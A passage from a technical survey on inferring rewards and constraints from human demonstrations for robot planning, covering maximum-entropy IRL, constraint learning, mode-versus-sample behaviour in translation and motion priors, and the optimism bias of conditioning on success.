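Any positive density is the exponential of its logarithm, so reading the logarithm as a reward is justified only if people choose whole trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how this reading can fail if people choose differently. Three equally good routes connect two places. At the first junction, drivers can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Drivers who choose among whole routes take each a third of the time. Drivers who choose with equal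 probability at each junction take route 3 half the time and the others a quarter each. If we read the logarithm of those frequencies as a reward, the layout of the roads alone makes route 3's reward $\ln 2$ higher than that of the other routes.

### What people could not do

A density fitted to people's trajectories can reflect several things besides their preferences, including the layout of the environment. It can also reflect availability, because people choose among the trajectories that are possible for them at the time.

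Suppose a short route and a long route lead to the same office. Over 100 days, roadworks closed the short one on 50, and people took it whenever it was open. A prior fitted only to the routes taken gives each a probability of one half. The short route's reward lead is then $\ln 1=0$, which would mean that people are indifferent, even though they always chose the short route when it was open.

A planner that uses this prior can go wrong in two ways. The first is by counting closures twice. If the short route has an even chance of being open today, it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the long route scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the planner takes the long route. The chance of closure has lowered the short route's score twice, once through the recordings and again through the feasibility likelihood. If the prior reflected only people's preference between the routes, the chance of closure would count once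 and the planner would take the short route.

In the other, the prior still reflects a constraint that no longer exists. After the roadworks end, the short route is always open, but the two routes still have equal scores, so the planner has no reason to choose the one everybody wants. If the road had been closed on 60 of the 100 days, the short route would score 0.4 and the long route 0.6, and the planner would take the long route every day after the roadworks ended. The detour around the drawer in the follow-up to CLAMP is the same error in a continuous form.

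Double counting is harmless when the constraint is absolute and still in force. If a wall blocked a path during the demonstrations and still blocks it now, the path's score is zero times zero, which is correct. Double counting causes errors when the constraint is graded, such as a chance of closure or a penalty for passing near an obstacle, or when it has changed since the demonstrations. The worst case is a path that was never available and has now opened. Its fitted probability is close to zero, so its learned reward is hugely negative because of the old constraint, not because of what people want.

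### Normalising over what was available

If somebody recorded which roads were open on each day, the repair is simple. Let $C_i$ be the set of trajectories available to the demonstrator on day $i$, and divide by the sum over that set only:

$$p(\tau\mid C_i)=\frac{\exp R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'\in C_i}\exp R(\tau')}\qquad\text{for }\tau\in C_i.$$

The gradient becomes the demonstrated features minus the features expected over the available trajectories. On a day when the short route is closed, the long route is the only member of $C_i$, so the demonstrated and expected features are equal and the day has no effect on the weights. In this example people always take the short route when it is open, so every open day increases that route's estimated reward. The estimate would grow without limit, so in practice large weights must be penalized. The planner then uses $\exp R(\tau)$ as its prior and multiplies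 it by today's feasibility, so feasibility is counted only once.

The taxi model already did part of this by summing, for each trip, over routes to that trip's destination. Ziebart and colleagues also restricted the sum to a class of "reasonably good paths", which made the computation faster and limited routes that go round in circles. This restriction is an assumption about which routes the drivers had to choose from.

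A robot can infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they compared it with the cheaper, fuller packet beside it concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

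The researchers tested the effect in four simulated grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best path from one set while the robot assumed the person was choosing from another, with 24 cases for each kind of mismatch. The researchers measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. Average regret was close to zero when the best path was in both sets. It was 0.23 when the robot's set had all the person's options plus a better one, as with the closed road. When the robot's set also left out some of the person's real options, average regret rose to 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7.

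In such a worst case, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. The person has only bad paths to choose from and takes the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot considers is shorter and has even less lava, so the robot infers that the person wants a long walk through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since that makes this case less likely. The inference can still be wrong, though. The drivers in the road example look indifferent because the model assumes an option they lacked on half the days.

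Recording only the outcome also keeps detours out of the data. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) treats a reward as the log-probability of an event, such as the room being clean. Ordinary IRL is then the case in which the expert makes the event happen at every step, and it needs complete demonstrations. If the event has to happen only once, pictures of clean rooms are enough, and the robot works out how to clean the room under its own constraints. But examples of outcomes don't show how the task should be done, so they would not help with the rope around the can in the experiment by Osa and colleagues, where the robot had to follow the loop.

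### Inferring the constraint

Often nobody recorded which routes were closed. Route counts alone can't separate constraint from preference, because people who prefer the short route but find it closed every other day leave the same 50–50 record as people who choose at random when both routes are open.

Scobee and Sastry assume that the reward is known and look for the constraints that best explain the behaviour. For a proposed constraint set $C$ and $N$ demonstrations, the likelihood is

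$$p(\mathcal D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal D}\exp R(\tau)$$

if every demonstration obeys $C$, and zero if any one breaks it. Here $Z(C)$ is the sum of exponentiated rewards over the trajectories that $C$ still allows. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint can raise the likelihood only by making $Z(C)$ smaller. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most behaviour that the reward predicts and nobody showed.

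Suppose the known reward predicts that people will go straight ahead on 70% of trips, left on 20% and right on 10%, but on ten recorded trips they went left six times and right four times. Forbidding the straight path divides the probability of each recorded trip by 0.3, which makes the ten trips together about 170,000 times as likely. If one person had gone straight ahead, the constraint would have a likelihood of zero.

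Taken literally, this criterion would forbid everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time, each of them on a single state, action or feature:

1. With the constraints found so far, compute what proportion of predicted trajectories would involve each state, action or feature.
2. Discard every candidate that some demonstration breaks.
3. Add the remaining candidate that rules out the largest proportion.
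4. Stop when a further constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the predictions by less than a set threshold.

The greedy search may not find the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that the combination it finds always rules out at least about 63% of the probability that the best combination of the same size would rule out.

The first test used a 9-by-9 grid and 100 simulated demonstrations. The method found constraints of all three kinds but missed one, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The start and the goal were in the bottom corners, so that move would have been rare even without the ban, and its absence from the data was unsurprising. In general, the method can't detect a ban on something that the reward already makes unattractive. Missing such a ban hardly matters for a planner with the same reward and a similar task, but it might matter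 if the goal changes.

They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The method detected an obstacle in the middle but missed part of it, and it wrongly marked three free squares as blocked. To obtain the reward, the researchers had first fitted maximum-entropy IRL to people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The road example lacks such earlier data. If we had it from before the roadworks, we could learn the preference first and then attribute the change in behaviour to the closures.

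Even then, the method would not find roadworks that come and go, because it requires every demonstration to obey the constraint and the drivers used the short route on 50 days. For the same reason, one volunteer who carelessly steps on the obstacle can rule out that square as a constraint. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this weakness.

### Learning constraints from safe behaviour

Recovering a constraint when the reward is known is now called inverse constraint learning, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning when the methods come from reinforcement learning. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a common method that alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to maximize reward under the current estimate of the constraint. The second trains a classifier to distinguish the states that policy visits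 from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the new constraint. In the next round, this constraint forbids states that the policy visited to earn more reward but the expert avoided.

Running such policies on a real machine to see where they go can be dangerous. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) instead fit a model of the dynamics to safe demonstrations, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and use the model to predict what would have happened. If a changed version would have received more reward than the expert did, they treat that as evidence of a constraint.

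Inferring constraints from an expert's demonstration is provably sound under ideal conditions. Suppose the expert's trajectory earns the most reward of all the permitted ones. If an alternative followed by its best permitted continuation would earn more, that alternative must break a constraint at some step. The proof requires the correct reward, the true dynamics and an optimal expert. If the reward includes only travel time, for example, a driver who avoids a faster road because it is ugly will seem to face a constraint.

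In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions the method learned overlapped the true ones with an average score of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, scored 0.43, even though it also received recordings that could include violations. Zhang and colleagues then used the learned constraints to train policies for five simulated robots. These policies committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE's. On one four-legged robot, violations fell from 88 steps in 1,000 to 3. Reward rose on two of the five tasks and fell on the other three in exchange for fewer violations.

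The need for a known reward is a serious restriction for a planner that must learn its reward from the same people. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement. The method sorts demonstrations into groups, fits separate reward weights to each group with maximum-entropy IRL, and infers the constraints that all the groups share. Differences between people help, because if commuters, tourists and delivery drivers want different things from a route but all avoid one street, a closure explains this better than a common dislike. The method would still mistake a dislike that everybody shares for a constraint.

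In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) add constraints to control as inference. Their objective combines reward and compliance with the constraints that the demonstrations follow, and it can handle several types of constraint at once.

An engineer can put a learned constraint into the feasibility likelihood while it holds and delete it once it has gone.

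### Demonstrators with different abilities

A learned constraint may contain more than the rule the demonstrator followed. A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. No safe demonstration will show this car at that speed 30 metres from the wall, because a crash is certain from there. The demonstrations are therefore the same whether the driver avoids only hitting the wall or avoids every state from which hitting it is inevitable.

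Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that inverse constraint learning recovers the larger of these two sets, given a perfect solver and demonstrations that cover all the safe states. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube, and it depends on the vehicle. A second car with brakes twice as strong needs only 20 metres to stop, but the learned constraint would still keep it from travelling at 20 metres per second within 40 metres of the wall.

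The researchers checked this by simulating an agile car and a clumsy one, which had weaker control over its speed and steering, as they avoided a round obstacle. With about 200 pairs of start and goal, the inferred region nearly matched the obstacle for the agile car and was larger for the clumsy one. Both regions resembled the sets that a standard solver computed from the known dynamics. A constraint learned from the clumsy car would therefore make the agile one overcautious. Using the agile car's constraint for the clumsy car does little harm, because the planner starts from nearly the true obstacle and can compute where the clumsy car has to brake. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids, but they have not tested this.

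Differences in ability also affect which demonstrations a robot can copy. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) trained an arm with three working joints partly on demonstrations from an arm with seven. The seven-joint arm could move an object around an obstacle in many ways, but the three-joint arm could do so in only two. Their method weights each demonstration by the product of a feasibility score and an optimality score. To score feasibility, it simulates the three-joint arm trying to follow the demonstration and measures how far the arm strays from it. To score optimality, it compares the demonstration's return with the best return of any feasible demonstration from a similar start.

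Only 1% of the 1,000 demonstrations were good ones from the three-joint arm. Half of the rest were poor attempts by the same arm, and the other half were good ones by the seven-joint arm. With the weights, the arm earned more reward than with any of four existing imitation methods, both in simulation and on a real robot. The method needs a simulator of the robot and a known return for each demonstration.

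These weights help when demonstrators can do more than the robot, but not when they can do less, as in the road example. In that case the robot can follow every demonstration, so every feasibility score is high. The optimality score compares demonstrations only with one another, so a limitation that all the demonstrators share doesn't lower it.

No number of demonstrations can reveal the rewards in states that the demonstrator could not reach. Earlier proofs showed that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve this kind of ambiguity about rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs with a method for choosing which dynamics to use. The method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations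 under the dynamics where the remaining uncertainty would most affect behaviour. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

The guarantee assumes an expert who is optimal for the choice model, with a known rationality coefficient. The error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that. In the road example, a learner of this kind would ask for demonstrations on days when the short route is open, because a driver's choice depends on the reward only on those days.

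## Why the most probable trajectory differs from typical human behaviour

Maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrators' average features, but a planner reproduces those averages only if it samples from the fitted distribution. A planner that picks the mode, the most probable trajectory, returns the same trajectory every time, and its features can be quite different from the averages. In the two-route example, people take route A 80% of the time, while this planner always takes it. Most people do take route A, but a long trajectory combines many such choices, and the most probable one can be one that nobody has ever taken.

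### A hundred choices of lane

Suppose a road has a wide lane and a narrow one. At each of 100 steps, drivers take the wide lane with probability 0.7, whatever they did before. The most probable trajectory stays in the wide lane for all 100 steps, because replacing any wide-lane step with a narrow-lane one multiplies the trajectory's probability by 3/7. But a typical driver takes the wide lane about 70 times, and about 19 drivers in 20 take it between 61 and 79 times.

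| Steps in the wide lane | Probability of one such trajectory | Number of such trajectories | Share of all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 70 | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.09 |

The most probable trajectory (the mode) is about 100 billion times as probable as any single trajectory with 70 wide steps. But there are so many trajectories with 70 wide steps that together they make up about 9% of all trips, while the mode would occur about three times in 10¹⁶ trips.

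*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. All heads is the most probable sequence, but the chance of getting it shrinks exponentially with the number of tosses. A long sequence of tosses will almost always belong to the *typical set*, the sequences whose log-probability per toss is close to the average. The all-heads sequence lies outside this set because its probability is too high.

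The mode is still useful for prediction. If we guess a driver's lane at every step, always guessing the wide one will be right about 70 times in 100. Guessing with a trajectory sampled from the model will be right only about 58 times, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This is a good reason for Ziebart and colleagues to have compared the taxi drivers' routes with the most probable one. But the most probable trajectory is a poor example of how people drive, because it never uses the other lane, which drivers choose about 30% of the time.

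### Gaussian motions

Suppose a person's hand wobbles around an average path. Its sideways deviations at 100 moments are independent and Gaussian, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The mode of this distribution is the average path itself, where every deviation is zero. A sample's squared distance from the mode is the sum of 100 squared deviations, each of which averages 1, so the distance is about √100 = 10 units and rarely differs from that by more than 2. Fewer than one sample in a trillion comes within 5 units of the mode.

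The density at the mode is e⁵⁰ times the density 10 units away, but the region around the mode has so little volume in 100 dimensions that samples almost never land there.

If no other term in the objective interferes, CLAMP's most probable (MAP) trajectory has zero random noise from the fitted prior at every step. The planned motion is then smoother than any demonstration, unless people's paths differ only by shifting as a whole, in which case each demonstration is as smooth as the average. Rana and colleagues' proposed warning for improbable trajectories would not flag this difference, because no trajectory has a higher prior density than the planned one.

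Image models show a similar effect. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered image generators towards the regions of highest probability density. They got blank images, blurry pictures or cartoon-like drawings, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, even though the training data contained no cartoons. In practice, ordinary sampling never produced images with such high density. Blurring an image also raised its likelihood, and on a set of face photographs the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained. A MAP motion without the wobble is roughly analogous to the blurred photograph.

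### The choice of coordinates

The most probable route in a list of separate routes stays the same however we describe the routes, but the mode of a continuous quantity can depend on the description. This is because a density is probability per unit of something, such as per second or per metre per second, and a change of variable can stretch some regions more than others.

Suppose people take a median of 2 seconds to reach for a cup 1 metre away, and the logarithm of the time $T$ follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. The density of $T$ peaks at 1.6 seconds. We could equally describe the same reaches by their average speed, $v=1/T$, whose density is

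$$p_v(v)=p_T(T)\left|\frac{dT}{dv}\right|.$$

This density peaks at 0.39 metres per second, which corresponds to a reach of 2.6 seconds. So one MAP planner reaches in 1.6 seconds and the other in 2.6, although both use the same information about people. A planner that samples behaves the same way under either description, and half of its reaches take less than 2 seconds.

A linear change of variable, such as from centimetres to metres, doesn't change which trajectory is most probable, but a nonlinear one generally does. The conversion from a robot's joint angles to the position of its gripper is nonlinear. CLAMP learns its prior over gripper positions and velocities, whereas *Motion Planning Diffusion* learns one over curves in joint angles. Even if both priors fitted the same demonstrations perfectly, their most probable motions would generally differ.

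The choice of variable also affects the interpretation of the log-density as a reward. Changing from time $T$ to speed $v$ adds $\log|dT/dv|$ to the learned reward, although this term doesn't reflect anyone's preferences.

### When variation is error

Whether a planner should reproduce the variation in people's behaviour depends on what causes it. If the drivers in the lane example always want the wide lane and drift out of it through inattention, the planner should not copy the drift. The mode is the trajectory they intended, even though none of them drove it.

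*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) illustrates this with spelling. Suppose each word in a large collection of good 100-word stories is misspelled with probability 1/10. A perfect model of the resulting texts would produce samples with ten errors on average, and only about 3 samples in 100,000 would have none. Yet the most probable text has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

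The maximum-entropy model also gives a reason to prefer the mode, if we accept its account of human choice. In the lane example, the learned reward for a step in the wide lane exceeds that for a step in the narrow lane by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The mode therefore earns about 85 over the trip, and a typical driver earns about 59. If the reward is correct and the remaining randomness has no value to the driver, the driver would prefer the mode.

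### When variation is preference or caution

Suppose a driver glances at the mirror during 4% of seconds. In a model that treats each second separately, not glancing is always more probable, so the most probable trajectory contains no glances. A planner that follows this trajectory would omit a safety measure. A better model might include the time since the last glance, and its most probable trajectory could then contain glances at sensible intervals.

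People can also want variety itself. Someone who eats rice on 70% of evenings may not want it every evening. The reward for a week of dinners then depends on the whole sequence, and a model that adds up separate rewards for each evening can't represent this dependence.

In other cases, drivers' behaviour varies in response to something missing from the recordings. For example, they may leave the wide lane to give cyclists room. The most probable trajectory would then stay in the wide lane behind every cyclist or, worse, alongside them.

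Lane counts alone can't separate these explanations, because inattentive drivers and careful ones can both take the wide lane 70% of the time. We would also need to record the circumstances. Suppose there is a cyclist ahead at 30% of steps, and drivers take the narrow lane at 95% of those steps but at only 2% of the others. They still take the narrow lane about 30% of the time overall, but cyclists now explain nearly all of those choices. If the model includes cyclists, its most probable trajectory takes the narrow lane whenever there is a cyclist ahead and the wide lane otherwise. This keeps the drivers' caution and removes the narrow-lane choices made with no cyclist ahead, which may well be lapses.

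If cyclists make no difference, the cause could still be something else that nobody recorded. Researchers could also test whether the behaviour changes when people have more practice, more time or a stronger incentive to be accurate. Lapses should become rarer, while a stable preference should persist. Another test is to show the drivers both kinds of trip and ask which they would want from an automated car. Their answers may also contain mistakes, but not those caused by lapses of attention at the wheel.

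### Evidence from machine translation

The clearest early evidence about modes, or most probable outputs, came from neural machine translation. These systems assign a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a translation is the product of its words' probabilities. For years, researchers looked for the most probable translation with *beam search*, which keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step and so can miss it.

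In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the most probable translation under a neural translation model for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. Exact search is possible because each added word lowers a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, beam search scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1.

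An empty output can be the most probable one because the probability of a full translation is the product of the probabilities of many choices. If a translation requires 20 choices and the model gives each a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more probable than that, although the system would almost never produce one by sampling. This is more likely to happen with longer sentences, and the most probable output was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 words or word pieces.

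Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for failing to represent what an adequate translation is. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that much of the problem came from taking the mode. They compared samples, beam-search outputs and human translations for English paired with German, Nepali and Sinhala. The samples reproduced the lengths and word patterns of the human translations fairly well, while the beam-search outputs departed from them and were usually shorter. When they drew 1,000 samples for each sentence in held-out data, the empty translation appeared for between 7% and 29% of sentences, depending on the language pair, and only about once for each of those sentences.

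Single samples were nevertheless worse translations than beam-search outputs. On the test sets, they averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search averaged 28.6. So matching people's statistics didn't make individual outputs good, which supports the view that some of the variation was error.

Eikema and Aziz therefore tried *minimum Bayes risk*, a rule that chooses the candidate with the highest average similarity to the other samples. An empty translation does badly because it resembles none of them. With 30 samples per sentence, the rule scored 28.8, about the same as beam search. It did worse than beam search for German and better for the language pairs with little training data. Which candidate the rule chooses depends on how similarity is measured. In the lane example, counting the steps on which two trajectories agree favours staying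 in the wide lane, whereas comparing their total time in the wide lane favours spending about 70 steps there.

Yoshida and colleagues later gave a more specific explanation of bad modes. They imagine a paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a training set in which a small fraction of the examples are drawn from ten fixed bad outputs. Even if only one example in a trillion is bad, each bad output is more probable than any single good abstract. A model that matched this distribution perfectly would therefore have a bad mode, although only one in a trillion of its samples would be bad. Rare mistakes can make the mode bad when they repeat the same few outputs, whereas scattered mistakes, as in the spelling example, make samples bad.

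They also found empty modes in larger models. The mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts given to LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. But when they fixed the output length in a translation model and a story-writing model, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length was sufficient. The search needed too much computation beyond 12 words or word pieces, so this is good evidence only for short texts.

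The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) lists the mode's low probability as one explanation for its poor quality, because small estimation errors can then determine which output is the mode. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that researchers should not judge a model by its mode alone, but looks for a cause of bad modes other than their low probability. The fixed-length results support that approach, since the most probable output of a given length was usually good even though its probability was also tiny.

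According to Aboulalaâ, beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026. These systems usually sample, with two adjustments that favour probable words. One is a temperature, which works like the one in Levine's model. The other keeps only the smallest set of next words whose total probability reaches a threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports a temperature of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95. At that temperature, the drivers in the lane example would be in the wide lane 80 times instead of 70. The threshold removes rare precautions as well as rare mistakes. A driver model with the same threshold would never glance at the mirror, because not glancing already has a probability of 0.96.

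Robot planners such as CLAMP fix the number of time steps, so they have no direct counterpart to the empty translation, but repeated errors could still matter for more flexible priors. Suppose two of 100 recordings show a motionless arm because somebody started recording too early. Those two are nearly identical, while the other 98 all differ, so a flexible density model could put its highest peak on the motionless arm. A single Gaussian can't form a separate peak there, although the two recordings would still distort its mean and covariance.

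### Energy-based priors

A Gaussian prior has one peak, so it is a poor model of trajectories that can pass a table on either side. *Energy-based models* can have many peaks. They are neural networks that give each trajectory an energy, a number that is lower for trajectories like those in the training data. A trajectory's probability density is proportional to the exponential of its negative energy.

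In *Learning Implicit Priors for Motion Optimization*, Lambert, Le and colleagues add such an energy to a planner's other costs and search for the MAP trajectory. For long tasks, their network scores the state at each stage separately. This alone would allow neighbouring states to be far apart, so they add a hand-written penalty on the distance between them. Part of the trajectory's smoothness therefore comes from this penalty rather than from the data.

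In a simulated navigation task, the planner succeeded in 69% of cases after 5 rounds of optimisation and in 88% after 50. A policy that directly imitated the same kind of data succeeded in 4%. The researchers also used 500 demonstrations to teach a robot arm to pour from a glass among obstacles. Hand-written control programs generated those demonstrations, so the variation in them isn't human variation. The planner reduces the prior's influence towards the end of its search, so the hand-written costs have more influence on the final motion.

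The energy's gradient is enough to search for a mode, but drawing samples from an energy-based model of whole trajectories is difficult. *Motion Planning Diffusion* uses a different kind of model partly for that reason.

### Sampling from the posterior

The prior in *Motion Planning Diffusion* is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from example trajectories. The planner starts with a batch of random curves, usually 100, and removes noise from them in 15 steps. During the last few steps, it also adjusts each curve to reduce a penalty for collisions, violated joint limits, missing the goal and jerky motion. Because the curves start from different noise, some can go left of an obstacle and others right.

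The planner departs from exact posterior sampling in several ways. It raises the prior to the power 0.25 in the final steps, because the prior may contain few trajectories that fit between new obstacles. In the lane example, an exact sampler with that weight would take the wide lane only about 55 times in 100, so even its averages would no longer match people's. The planner also adds little or no fresh noise after the start, because noise could push a safe trajectory into an obstacle. Finally, the robot can carry out only one trajectory, and the user decides how to choose it. If the rule is to take the shortest of 100, the robot's paths will be consistently shorter than the model's typical ones.

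Most of the priors came from software. The original 2023 version of *Motion Planning Diffusion* generated its training data with RRT-Connect, an algorithm that searches for collision-free paths, then smoothed and optimised the results. The data contained 20 trajectories for each of 500 pairs of start and goal. In the hardest simulated test with unfamiliar obstacles, an arm among spheres, its batch included at least one collision-free trajectory in 93% of problems. The figure was 78% for the diffusion prior without cost adjustments, 45% for a different generative model whose samples the researchers optimised afterwards, and 28% for GPMP2 starting from a straight line.

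The extended version also took its simulated priors from RRT-Connect. In a warehouse scene with new obstacles, 73.5% of its trajectories were valid, meaning free of collisions and within the joint limits, compared with 18.4% from the prior alone. These results show that a learned prior helps a planner find feasible paths, but not whether it preserves human behaviour, because no person supplied the paths.

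People supplied the prior for only one task, in which an arm moved a tea box from a small shelf to a large one. A user guided the arm through about 100 demonstrations, which were then varied with small random changes to make about 4,000 training trajectories. When the researchers put new objects in the way, the prior alone produced no collision-free trajectories. Optimising samples after drawing them made 37% of trajectories valid, while adjusting them during sampling made 78% valid. The second method's valid trajectories were also more varied, scoring 59.5 against 28.0 on a measure of how much they differed.

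A planner can score well on diversity without behaving like people. Some of the variation in the training data came from the added noise, and the measure doesn't compare how often the robot and the demonstrator chose each route. If the demonstrator went left of an object nine times in ten, a planner that went left half the time could score higher on diversity than one that matched the demonstrator.

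## What changes when outcomes are uncertain

Most of the planners described so far assume that an action has a known result. If the mug can slip in the gripper, a trajectory contains chance events as well as choices. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of both, but the robot controls only its choices, and assuming that the task went well doesn't make the mug less likely to slip.

### Conditioning on good luck

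Suppose an agent can choose a safe act that gives a reward of 1, or a gamble that gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.05 and −10 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 0.05 × 5 − 0.95 × 10 = −9.25, so an agent that maximizes expected reward should choose the safe act.

Levine's model needs rewards of zero or less, so we subtract 5 from every payoff before taking exponentials. We start with no preference between the two acts:

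| Trajectory | Prior | Probability of "optimal" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| Gamble, win | 0.025 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Gamble, lose | 0.475 | 0.0000003 | 0.000004 |

Gambling is the more probable act under the posterior, and the MAP trajectory is a gamble that wins. Conditioning changes the odds of winning the gamble from 19 to 1 against to about 170,000 to 1 in favour. An agent that chose its acts with the posterior probabilities would gamble 73% of the time but still win only one gamble in 20, so its average payoff would be −6.5.

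Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no real policy can produce such a distribution. If a random transition has probability 0.05, trajectories that contain it can't occur more than 5% of the time, however high their reward.

A demonstration prior can contain the same error if researchers keep only the successful recordings. Suppose people carry the mug quickly 100 times and spill tea 60 times. If the researchers discard the recordings with spills and fit the prior to the other 40, nothing in the prior will make a planner slow down.

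### Two ways to value an action

Planners often compute values backwards from the last step. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the value of being in $s$. In Levine's model $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, which is close to the largest $Q$ when one action is much better than the rest. Conditioning on success gives

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big],$$

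whereas the ordinary calculation, or *backup*, uses the plain average over next states:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

With the original payoffs, the gamble has a value of $\ln(0.05\,e^{5}+0.95\,e^{-10})\approx2.0$ under the first formula and −9.25 under the second. The safe act has a value of 1 under both, so the gamble ranks higher only under the first. Choosing the best single trajectory leads to the same error, because the trajectory in which the gamble pays off scores $\ln0.05+5$, also about 2.0.

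The size of the loss hardly matters in the first formula. If the reward for losing were −1,000 instead of −10, the expected reward would fall to about −950, but the logarithm of the expected exponential would still be 2.0. The formula also favours variable outcomes in general. If the value of the next state is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the formula gives $m+v/2$, so an action with more variance scores higher even when the mean is the same.

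We can see why by rewriting the logarithm as a maximum over all the distributions $q$ that the next state could have:

$$\log\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[\exp V(s')\big]=\max_q\Big\{\mathbb E_{s'\sim q}\big[V(s')\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The calculation replaces the true probabilities $p$ with more favourable ones and subtracts a penalty for the change. In the gamble, moving nearly all the probability to the win gives a payoff of 5 minus a penalty of $\ln20\approx3.0$, or about 2.0. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics but is penalized for departing from the true ones.

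Gleave and Toyer give an example with two paths to a goal worth 1. The long path always reaches the goal, while the shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The penalty for assuming that the shortcut works is only $\ln2\approx0.7$, so the model favours the shortcut if later rewards are discounted heavily enough, even though the long path always has the higher expected return.

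### Keeping the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair uses *variational inference*, which replaces a posterior with the closest distribution of some chosen form. He requires the approximating distribution to use the true dynamics, so that only the policy can change:

$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,q(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The closest such distribution to the posterior is the one that maximises

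$$\mathbb E_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log q(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

which is expected reward plus the entropy of the policy. The corresponding backup is the ordinary one. The gamble is then worth −9.25 and the safe act 1, so the policy gambles with probability $e^{-9.25}/(e^{-9.25}+e^{1})$, or about once in 28,000 decisions instead of 73% of the time.

The repair also lets an algorithm estimate the objective from experience without knowing the transition probabilities, because they appear in both $q$ and the posterior and cancel out. But the method no longer simply conditions on success. People usually choose a variational family that they hope can match the posterior closely, whereas the restriction here deliberately rules out a close match. Levine admits that this makes the repair a little unsatisfying as probabilistic modelling.

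### Luck and preference in inverse reinforcement learning

The same mistake can distort rewards learned from people. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes 20 minutes and one with a level crossing, which takes 10 minutes if the barrier is up and 30 if it is down. The barrier is equally likely to be up or down, and the drivers don't know which when they choose. They care only about average time, so they choose each road equally often.

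Suppose also that other trips have shown that each minute lowers these drivers' reward by 0.1. A model that exponentiates the reward of each outcome and then averages gives the crossing road a weight of $\tfrac12(e^{-1}+e^{-3})=0.209$ and the other road $e^{-2}=0.135$. It therefore predicts that drivers will take the crossing road 61% of the time. They take it only half the time, so the model can fit their choices only by including a dislike of the crossing equivalent to about four minutes. If the model were fitted to these trips alone, with time as its only feature, it would give time a weight of zero, meaning that time doesn't matter to the drivers, because any other weight predicts a preference for the crossing road.

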